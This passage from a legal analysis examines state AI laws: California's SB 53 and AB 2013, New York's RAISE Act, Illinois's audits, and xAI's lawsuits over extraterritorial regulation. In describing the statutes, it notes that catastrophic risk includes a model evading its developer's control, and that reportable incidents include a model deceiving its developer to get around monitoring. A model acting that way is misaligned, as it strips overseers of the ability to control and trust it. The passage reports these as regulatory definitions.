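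Scope 3 failed because it concerns other companies' conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that companies would have had to collect the figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court considered neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement. SB 261 failed because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their plans.

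The ruling did not halt the first Scope 1 and 2 reports, which were due the next day. Scope 3 reports, which were to begin in 2027, are on hold, as SB 261 has been since November 2025. The trial court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, companies will no longer have to file the Scope 1 and 2 reports. The panel was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the constitutional questions are still open, and WilmerHale expects further appeals.

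The Ninth Circuit accepted that California has a substantial interest in reducing emissions, and it credited studies finding that companies required to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. Because companies report on all their sites, a large share of any cuts would occur in other states. A state may thus be able to reduce emissions from a factory in Ohio by making the owner publish the figures, even if it cannot order the factory to emit less.

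The same reasoning would help a state that asked an AI developer how much computing power it used for training. The state would have a weaker case if it asked the developer to estimate what other companies would do with the model.

### How critics and defenders read Ross

In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the drug manufacturers in the Illinois case, argues that Ross rejected only a rule against out-of-state effects and left in place an older rule against regulating out-of-state transactions. It says the older rule protects local control, because Indiana's voters would have no say if Illinois set the price of a sale in Indiana. Denning (2023), writing in the Cato Institute's annual review of the Supreme Court, also thinks the dormant Commerce Clause is stronger than the divided opinions in Ross suggest, though a Ninth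 Circuit judge had described it in 2021 as on its way to becoming a dead letter.

States that defend their laws can point out that footnote 1 describes people with no connection to the state. A manufacturer that sells to a national wholesaler, by contrast, knows that some of its drugs will end up in Chicago. On this reading, a state may regulate a sale elsewhere if the product is headed to the state's residents, and the dormant Commerce Clause mainly bans protectionism.

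The defenders' reading fits the words of the footnote better. The critics have the stronger appellate ruling, but it binds only the federal courts in the Eighth Circuit. California is in the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for Washington in 2026, and New York is in the Second, which ruled for Connecticut the same year. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which has yet to decide about that state.

*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* applies the decision to the internet. It argues that the validity of a state's rules for online services should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A service that can do this can apply California's rule only to users in California, much as packers now apply the state's pork rule only to pork sold there. This makes a rule easier to defend in court but less likely to change what the company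 does in other states.

### A short test

For a state law that sets conditions on how companies make something elsewhere, the rulings so far suggest asking:

1. Does the law treat local and outside companies alike, including in its exceptions? If not, it will probably fail, as the Massachusetts slaughterhouse exception did.
2. Does a company break the law only by selling or offering something in the state? Proposition 12 and the fuel standard both work this way. A law that penalizes a deal between two other states is in danger, even if the product later reaches the state.
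3. Can a company go on using the old method for customers elsewhere? If it can, the burden on interstate trade is easier to defend. If it cannot, Pike balancing becomes a serious threat, because five justices in Ross were willing to treat a forced change to a national supply chain as a substantial burden.
4. Is there a local benefit that a judge can recognize? The cantaloupe order failed because Arizona gained almost nothing from it.
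5. If the law makes companies publish something, does it ask for facts about their own operations? Predictions and other companies' conduct are much harder to justify.

A law against offering Californians any model whose developer had skipped certain safety tests would do well on the first two questions. It would do worse on the third if the tests had to happen during pretraining, because a developer normally pretrains one model for customers everywhere and cannot set aside a twentieth of it for California. A law requiring the same tests of anyone who trained a large model, even one Californians could not use, would fail the second question and come close to what footnote 1 describes.

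## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have put duties on AI developers before they began training a model, and so before they had anything to sell. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law California adopted a year later requires much less. New York and Illinois have since copied most of that law, but the three states differ in what connection a developer must have to the state for its law to apply. New York added a filing requirement, and Illinois added a similar one and annual outside audits.

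### The bill Newsom vetoed

State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by retraining one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. Before "beginning to initially train" a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, put senior staff in charge of a written safety protocol, publish the protocol with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general.

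The bill also required the developer to assess whether the trained model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, before offering it to the public or using it for anything except training and evaluation. It prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

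The bill had no territorial clause, which would specify what link to the state brings a company under the law. A developer was any person who performed the initial training of a covered model, wherever that happened. The bill mentioned a link to California only in its definition of critical infrastructure, which covered systems whose failure would do serious damage in the state.

OpenAI, which wanted Congress to regulate AI instead, suggested that companies would leave California to avoid the bill. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would still apply to companies elsewhere that offered their services to Californians. He was describing an ordinary market-access rule, but the bill's text was broader. A Texas company that trained a large enough model would have counted as a developer even if no Californian could use the model.

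For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill. In *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislative staff replied that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The same overlap makes it hard to tell what the later laws have changed.

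### The three laws side by side

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, calls it a pared-down version of SB 1047 and notes that it lacks several of the earlier bill's testing and safety requirements.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The original prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and the audits and cut the maximum fines to $1 million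 and $3 million. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires annual audits but does not restrict deployment.

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk" and define it in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The harm can happen anywhere, so deaths in Ohio count under California's law.

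The table is based on the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained such a model or begun to | Same | Nearly the same |
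| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Territorial clause | None | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" | None, except for the filing |
| Published safety framework (large only) | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | Same | Same |
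| Summaries of risks from internal use (large only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the regulator agrees to the schedule | Same as New York |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Same, if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Filing and fee (large only) | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
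| Outside audit (large only) | None | None | Every year |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Maximum fine (large only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |

A large developer's central duty is to write and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages internal use of its models. It can be fined for not following the framework. But no state specifies the level of risk at which a developer must act or what it must then do. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles"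 these matters, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the fines in all three laws apply only to large ones.

### What connects a developer to each state

SB 53 has no territorial clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", regardless of location. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available to any third party, so that doesn't require a link to California either. On its wording alone, SB 53 is therefore not a market-access rule.

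Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state. A court would probably look for a link to California before it let the attorney general fine an out-of-state company, especially given the constitutional limits discussed in the pork case. Selling access to Californians would presumably be enough, but the statute doesn't say so. The question matters little for now because most leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

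New York's law covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the law as covering developers who make their models available in New York. That will be the usual link to the state, but training or running a model there would also be enough. The statute does not define "operating".

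The clause applies to models rather than companies. If a Texas company sells New Yorkers access to a model, it must also submit to New York summaries of the risks from using that model in its Texas offices. The law does not cover another model that only the company's staff in Texas develop and use.

A New York bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model has no duties under the law. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

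Illinois copied New York's filing requirement but not its general clause. The Illinois filing section prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" without a current statement. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports have no such limit and apply to frontier developers without reference to where they are or whom they serve.

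An Illinois court might also require, as under the biometric law, that the relevant events happened mainly in Illinois. If the court applied that rule strictly, SB 315 might cover almost no one, because the leading developers write their frameworks and investigate incidents mostly in California. The state would have to argue that the relevant event is offering the model to people in Illinois. Illinois legislators copied other language from New York's law but left out a sentence that would have avoided this problem.

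### Filing and paying in New York

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The filing requirement is the part of the New York law that most resembles a condition of market entry.

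The statement gives the company's names, its headquarters, its New York offices and three contacts. It also identifies major owners. For a privately held company, these are anyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the past five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

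The law prohibits a large developer from serving New Yorkers without filing, but the penalty is small. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid fees. A full year without filing would cost $365,000 in penalties, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The attorney general could perhaps also seek up to $1 million, since the statement is arguably a document the company must transmit under the act.

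The statute does not let the office take a model offline, and it does not require officials to approve models. The filing is therefore more like registering a business than obtaining a license. It probably helps the state mainly by identifying who is responsible for each company and whom to contact after an incident. The office can write further rules, including on what developers must report or publish, so the requirements could grow without a new statute.

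### Training, internal use and deployment

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and some duties apply from then on. Others depend on internal use or deployment.

| Stage | Duties |
|---|---|
| Training | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, no punishing safety staff who report serious dangers. For large developers, a framework that also covers the security of unreleased weights, and a filing if they train in New York or Illinois. |
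| Internal use | For large developers, regular summaries to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk, and a framework that covers the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. |
| Deployment | A transparency report on the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. |
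| Any stage | Reports of critical safety incidents. |

*New York's duties also require one of its three links between the model and the state.*

Training brings a company under these laws, but they contain very few rules about how to train. None requires a developer to test a model partway through training, and none lets the state stop a training run. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training started and an assessment before most internal use. Under SB 53, a developer with a framework already in place can begin a new training run without notifying the state.

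The duties on internal use are also weaker than they look. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this provision does not directly require it to make one. The duty to assess arises indirectly, because the developer's framework must describe how it assesses such risks and the developer must follow that framework.

States could learn more from incident reports. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could discover such behavior in a model it has never released. It has 15 days to report the incident to California and will have 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois.

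### Illinois's audits

Few of the leading developers' staff work in Illinois, yet its law is the strictest of the three. Starting in 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and must be given access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

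The report must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

An auditor hired to satisfy Illinois will therefore do most of the work in places like San Francisco. Inspectors similarly visit Iowa farms under California's pork rule. But farmers can keep certified and ordinary pigs apart. An AI developer has one framework covering all its frontier models, so it can't have the Illinois part audited separately.

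Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year from American customers after the cost of serving them, and an audit costs $3 million. If Illinois accounts for 4% of those earnings, roughly its share of the country's population, leaving the state would cost $20 million a year, so the developer pays for the audit. The audit's cost is fixed, like that of the laboratory test in the heater example, so the developer saves nothing by limiting it to Illinois. People in Ohio can also read the published report, even though their state didn't require it.

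Most objections to the bill concerned the audits. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbor from acting as an auditor (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Later amendments added qualifications for auditors, but TechNet still worried that they would have to make highly subjective judgments without established national standards.

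Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. That objection seems inconsistent with the text, because the audit applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. He also worried that smaller companies could become frontier developers by adapting open models. This is slightly more plausible, because Illinois's definition is less explicit than those of California and New York, which require that the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

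A more serious weakness is that the auditor compares the developer's conduct largely with the developer's own framework. A company that promised very little and kept its promise would pass. The audit can show that a developer skipped tests it had promised, but it may not show whether those tests were hard enough.

### The 40% estimate

Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, although they have about 20% of the population. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* doesn't say how the lawmakers reached the estimate, so it's unclear whether it refers to customer spending, the number of users or the location of AI companies.

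If the estimate refers to spending, it implies that people and businesses in the three states spend more than two and a half times as much per head on AI as those in the rest of the country. That might be true of business customers, since California has so many technology companies and New York so many banks, but it seems much less likely for ordinary chatbot users. If the estimate counts where AI companies are based, it mostly reflects the companies headquartered in California and is of little use for judging the power to set conditions on sale.

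The three states' exact share of American customers matters less for these laws than it would for a rule on cars. A larger share gives a developer more reason to stay, but even 20% would be worth far more than the cost of a framework, some reports and an audit. Because those costs are mostly fixed, the developer also has little reason to make a state-specific version, whatever the states' share.

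### Who supported the laws

OpenAI has moved from resisting state legislation to promoting it. In August 2025, it urged California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements (OpenAI, 2025). The news site PYMNTS reports that the company wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as passed lets California accept compliance with a federal standard only in place of its own incident-reporting rules, and signing the European code does not replace any duty.

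Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although it preferred federal rules. Both companies testified for the Illinois bill, and Schweikert lists Anthropic among those whose recommendations and requests shaped the bill's amendments. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously.

OpenAI now describes the three laws as a route to a "de facto national standard through reverse federalism", in which states set the rules first and Washington follows. It names published safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the essential elements. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. The audit requirement that Illinois added when it copied California's law may therefore spread to California.

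A company may support the rules because it thinks they are good, because they cost it little, or because it fears 50 different laws more. Kudon also wanted uniformity, and he complained that Illinois's audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework.

### How much companies have changed

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two laws have yet to take effect. The California legislature found in SB 53 that "the major artificial intelligence developers have already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, but it wanted a law because not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. Senator Scott Wiener's office said Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily committed to testing their models and setting up safety protocols, and that SB 53 would write those commitments into law.

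A framework at one of these companies is therefore poor evidence of a California effect. European rules are another possible cause, since OpenAI told California that the European code already contained requirements similar to many the state was considering. Researchers had the same problem measuring the effects of Proposition 65.

Before SB 53, a company could abandon or ignore its framework without breaking any law specific to frontier AI. Now a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It can be fined for breaking its own rules or for making misleading statements about whether it follows them. It can still weaken the framework if it explains why, and the threat of a fine gives it some reason to write vague promises. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for every company that could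 face it, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

The large developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, and this requirement is not limited to Californian users, so a company cannot comply by writing one for California alone. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether companies follow their frameworks everywhere. California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. The state's Office of Emergency Services will issue anonymized reports on incidents from January 2027. New York's reports will begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the fines, except for the daily penalties for not filing.

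### Whether the laws are a national standard

Many commentators already call these laws a national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reasons in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers will deploy their models in these three states as well as in the rest of the country. Another law firm, Crowell, reaches the same conclusion in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Brookings made the claim for SB 53 alone, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state.

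Most of the cost of a framework or a risk assessment is fixed, which is a reason to expect uniform practice across states. Brookings compares SB 53 with California's consumer privacy act, but that example is evidence against uniform practice, because many companies gave the act's rights only to Californians.

A developer can follow one set of practices in all three states despite the differences between their laws. Reporting incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework written to New York's standard of detail should satisfy all three states. The developer still has to send its reports to three regulators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

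The claim is therefore fair if it means that a large developer serving the whole country must meet the strictest version of each duty. But the laws set a national standard for disclosure much more than for safety, and the leading companies had accepted much of that standard in advance. Many of these companies are also based in California, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect of California's law comes from control over access to its market.

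New York and Illinois will provide better evidence than California of whether market-access rules can govern developers located elsewhere, because fewer frontier developers are based there and each state requires something that California does not. If a developer based in Texas files in New York in 2027 and submits to an Illinois audit in 2028, it will probably have done so because it has customers in those states. The evidence would be stronger if the company had opposed the laws and had never published a framework before.

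## xAI's suits against California and Colorado over how models are developed

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued two states over laws that concern how a developer made its model as well as what it sells. California requires developers to publish information about their training data. Colorado passed a law requiring them to guard against discrimination in decisions made with their models, which xAI said could mean retraining Grok. Only the Colorado suit argues that a state is regulating outside its borders, and no court has yet ruled on that argument.

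### What California asks about training data

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of a generative AI system's training data on their websites before making the system available to Californians. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law took effect on January 1, 2026, but covers releases since January 2022, including free ones. A developer that retrains or fine-tunes a system must post a new summary if the change materially affects what the system does or how well it performs.

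The law has no revenue threshold, so a two-person company in Ohio that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers the result to Californians must provide the same kind of summary as OpenAI. The law exempts a few kinds of systems, such as those used only for security or for operating aircraft.

AB 2013 is an ordinary market-access rule, because its disclosure duty arises only when Californians can use the system. A company can train a model however it likes and publish nothing if it keeps the model for internal use or offers it only outside California. But once the duty applies, the company has to describe things it did before the release, possibly years earlier and in another state.

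The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces the law's twelve topics. They fall into four groups:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent.
- **Content:** the number and types of data points, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information.
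- **Use:** how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.
- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and when it first used it.

None of this controls which data a developer uses. The published summaries are also very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on her drawings might learn of a source and a period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

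AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law, and its Justice Department has asked for money to enforce it.

Writing a summary is a fixed cost, so a developer has no reason to make a state-specific version.

### Why a judge refused to block AB 2013

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It argued that California was forcing it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, but none under the Commerce Clause.

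A Commerce Clause claim would have been hard to win. The duty depends on offering a system to Californians, and xAI could hardly have claimed to have no connection to the state, since it told the Colorado court a few months later that its principal place of business was in Palo Alto.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial enough to qualify for the more lenient of the two tests that courts also apply to product warnings. He applied the stricter test anyway and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

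xAI also argued that California wanted to change what Grok says by exposing its data to complaints about bias. Bernal pointed out that the language xAI quoted about biased data came from a labor federation that supported the bill. The statute itself does not ask about bias, as LawAI, a legal research institute, also notes. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint while objecting that the law did not define it.

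Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But in his ruling he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim later, if evidence showed that consumers get little from the summaries or that the law requires more than necessary.

### The appeal

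xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18, 2026. The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. It also says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, and its brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

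The published summaries weaken both sides' arguments. The phrase "public internet data" seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret or to help anyone choose a chatbot. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's objection would be stronger. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Most of AB 2013's topics cover facts a developer knows about its own conduct, such as when it collected its data and whether it paid for it. In this they resemble the reports on companies' own emissions that the same court had allowed nine days before the hearing. The copyright question may be harder because a dataset can contain billions of documents by other people, although the developer only has to say whether any of them are protected.

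As of November 28, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. The law remains in force, and the trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal ends.

The decision could affect other states' AI laws even though the case is not about state borders. xAI wants to limit the easier test to rules against misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI says accepting these arguments would cast doubt on many proposed AI transparency requirements. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish and report information, so a broad win for xAI could weaken all three.

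### What Colorado required

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed "with reservations" in May 2024, required more than disclosure. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's education, job, loan, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful differences in outcome that nobody intended. They also had to tell their business customers, the public and the attorney general how they handled that risk. Each violation could bring a $20,000 penalty.

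In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* of April 9, 2026, xAI argued that it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok to comply with the law, although the law did not tell developers how to train a model. xAI described methods such as adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that already contained the same sentence about a man.

Colorado's law defined a developer as a person "doing business" in Colorado who develops an AI system, and a consumer as any Colorado resident. It did not require the decision affecting the consumer to have any link to the state. xAI said it had no offices in Colorado, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also headquartered in California.

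### The patient at the out-of-state clinic

In the complaint's third count, xAI alleges that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders. Its example is a healthcare company that is not incorporated in Colorado and has no headquarters or offices there. The company licenses Grok, which xAI developed in California, and uses it in a medical decision about a Colorado resident who visits one of its clinics in another state.

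Suppose a clinic in Salt Lake City uses Grok to help make a health care decision about a patient who lives in Denver. Under Colorado's law, xAI counts as a developer because it does business with other customers in Colorado. Grok counts as high-risk because it helped with a health care decision, and the patient counts as a consumer because she lives in Colorado. The law therefore covers xAI's conduct, even though xAI made the model in California, the clinic is in Utah, and their contract has nothing to do with Colorado. If the next patient lives in Utah, the law does not apply to the decision about him.

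xAI compares this to *Styczinski*, the case about Minnesota's coin dealers, and cites footnote 1 of *Ross*, about out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. The complaint adds arguments from due process, the Tenth Amendment and the equal standing of the states.

In its third count, xAI also challenges a duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system. That duty applied to Coloradans wherever they were. A chatbot can usually estimate where a user is, but by location alone, a Coloradan on vacation in Florida looks like a Floridian. xAI could easily solve this by telling every user. Tailoring Grok's medical answers to one state's residents is harder, because xAI may not know where a clinic's patient lives. The clinic has her address, so xAI could require its customers to use different settings for Coloradans, but it would depend on them to do so.

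A law that protects residents wherever they go is more likely to change what a developer does for everyone, because the developer cannot easily tell whom the law covers. Covering residents outside the state also makes the law harder to defend in court. An exemption for conduct wholly outside the state, like the one in California's privacy act, would have excluded the clinic example.

### Weighing the burden

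The fourth count relies on Pike balancing. xAI argues that the burden on interstate trade was heavy because the company would have to change its products nationwide, and that retraining would take a lot of money and engineering work. It calls the local benefit speculative because the legislature made no findings that AI systems were discriminating, and other laws already ban discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. It also compares AI to railways, highways and the internet, which in its view need one national set of rules.

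The claim about nationwide changes matters most, as it did in *Ross*, but the complaint undermines it. xAI says that every way of complying would alter the model's training data, architecture or fine-tuning. Yet the complaint also describes system prompts, which are instructions the developer includes with every query, and filters that check answers before users see them. A developer can change either without retraining the model, and can use different ones for different customers. xAI has not yet had to answer the factual question of whether these measures would reduce discrimination enough to amount to reasonable care.

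### Colorado's best reply

The parties agreed to pause the case before Colorado had to respond to these claims. Colorado's best reply would start with xAI's own statements in the complaint that Grok has "many registered users in Colorado" and that xAI's customers include Colorado businesses. xAI needed to say something like this, because a company that did no business in Colorado would not have been a developer under the law and would have had no reason to sue. But these statements plainly show that xAI has a connection to the state, so footnote 1 is a poor fit.

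Colorado could also argue that the clinic example does not justify the order xAI wants, which would bar any enforcement of SB 24-205 against the company. If a Denver bank uses Grok to deny a Denver resident a loan, most of the relevant conduct happens in Colorado. Training the model in another state does not make the law extraterritorial, just as raising pigs in Iowa did not make California's law extraterritorial in *Ross*. A court could bar Colorado from applying the law to clinics in Utah and still let it apply the law to banks in Denver.

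xAI also overstates how easily it could become liable. The complaint says it would not matter how unforeseeable the effect on a Coloradan was. But the main duty, which the complaint quotes, covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's terms for ordinary users already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people's health care, jobs or loans. Its terms for businesses do not expressly prohibit them, so xAI could have reduced its exposure by changing a contract.

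*Styczinski* remains a problem for Colorado because the court held that Minnesota could not regulate dealers' trades outside the state, even though the dealers also did business there. The ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit, but its reasoning fits the Utah clinic closely. xAI therefore has a strong argument about decisions outside Colorado but a weak one about decisions inside it.

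### The pause and the replacement law

About two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which also set up a task force for such suits. The order claims that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", but the department joined on equal-protection grounds and left that argument to xAI. Both equal-protection claims concern how the law treats different groups of people. SB 24-205 did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

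xAI and Colorado then agreed to stop. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, the magistrate judge's order of April 27, barred the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement under SB 24-205, or under any law replacing it that the legislature passed in the same session. This covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI must request within 28 days of the state's adopting final rules. The order does not limit this protection to xAI, so other developers benefit from it too.

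Colorado's legislators were already working on a replacement for SB 24-205. A group that Polis convened had proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and asking developers for less information. On May 1, legislators introduced SB 26-189, which somewhat resembles that proposal, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The bill replaced SB 24-205 on May 14, about six weeks before the old law would have taken effect, and companies must comply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). But under the April order, the attorney general cannot punish violations of the new law until the court has ruled.

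The court has therefore not decided whether Colorado regulated beyond its borders, and it may never do so for SB 24-205. xAI can amend its complaint to challenge SB 26-189, but it will have to show that the new law also reaches decisions in other states. Courts assumed that the pork producers' claims were true, but xAI will need evidence if it wants a preliminary injunction, because it must show that it will probably win. Bernal gave little weight to hypotheticals. xAI alleges in its complaint that healthcare businesses use Grok, but its example of a clinic and a patient is hypothetical.

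### Which other laws are open to the same argument

How well xAI's argument would work against a frontier AI law depends on whether the law requires any link between the developer and the state. It also depends on whether the law holds the developer responsible for particular events elsewhere or only requires the developer to provide information about them.

| Law | Link to the state | Conduct elsewhere | Exposure to xAI's argument |
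|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | System is available to Californians | Developer describes data it collected anywhere | Low |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Developer reports on risks and incidents anywhere | Low for most developers |
| SB 53 (California) | None stated | Developer reports on risks and incidents anywhere | High for a developer with no tie to California, otherwise low |
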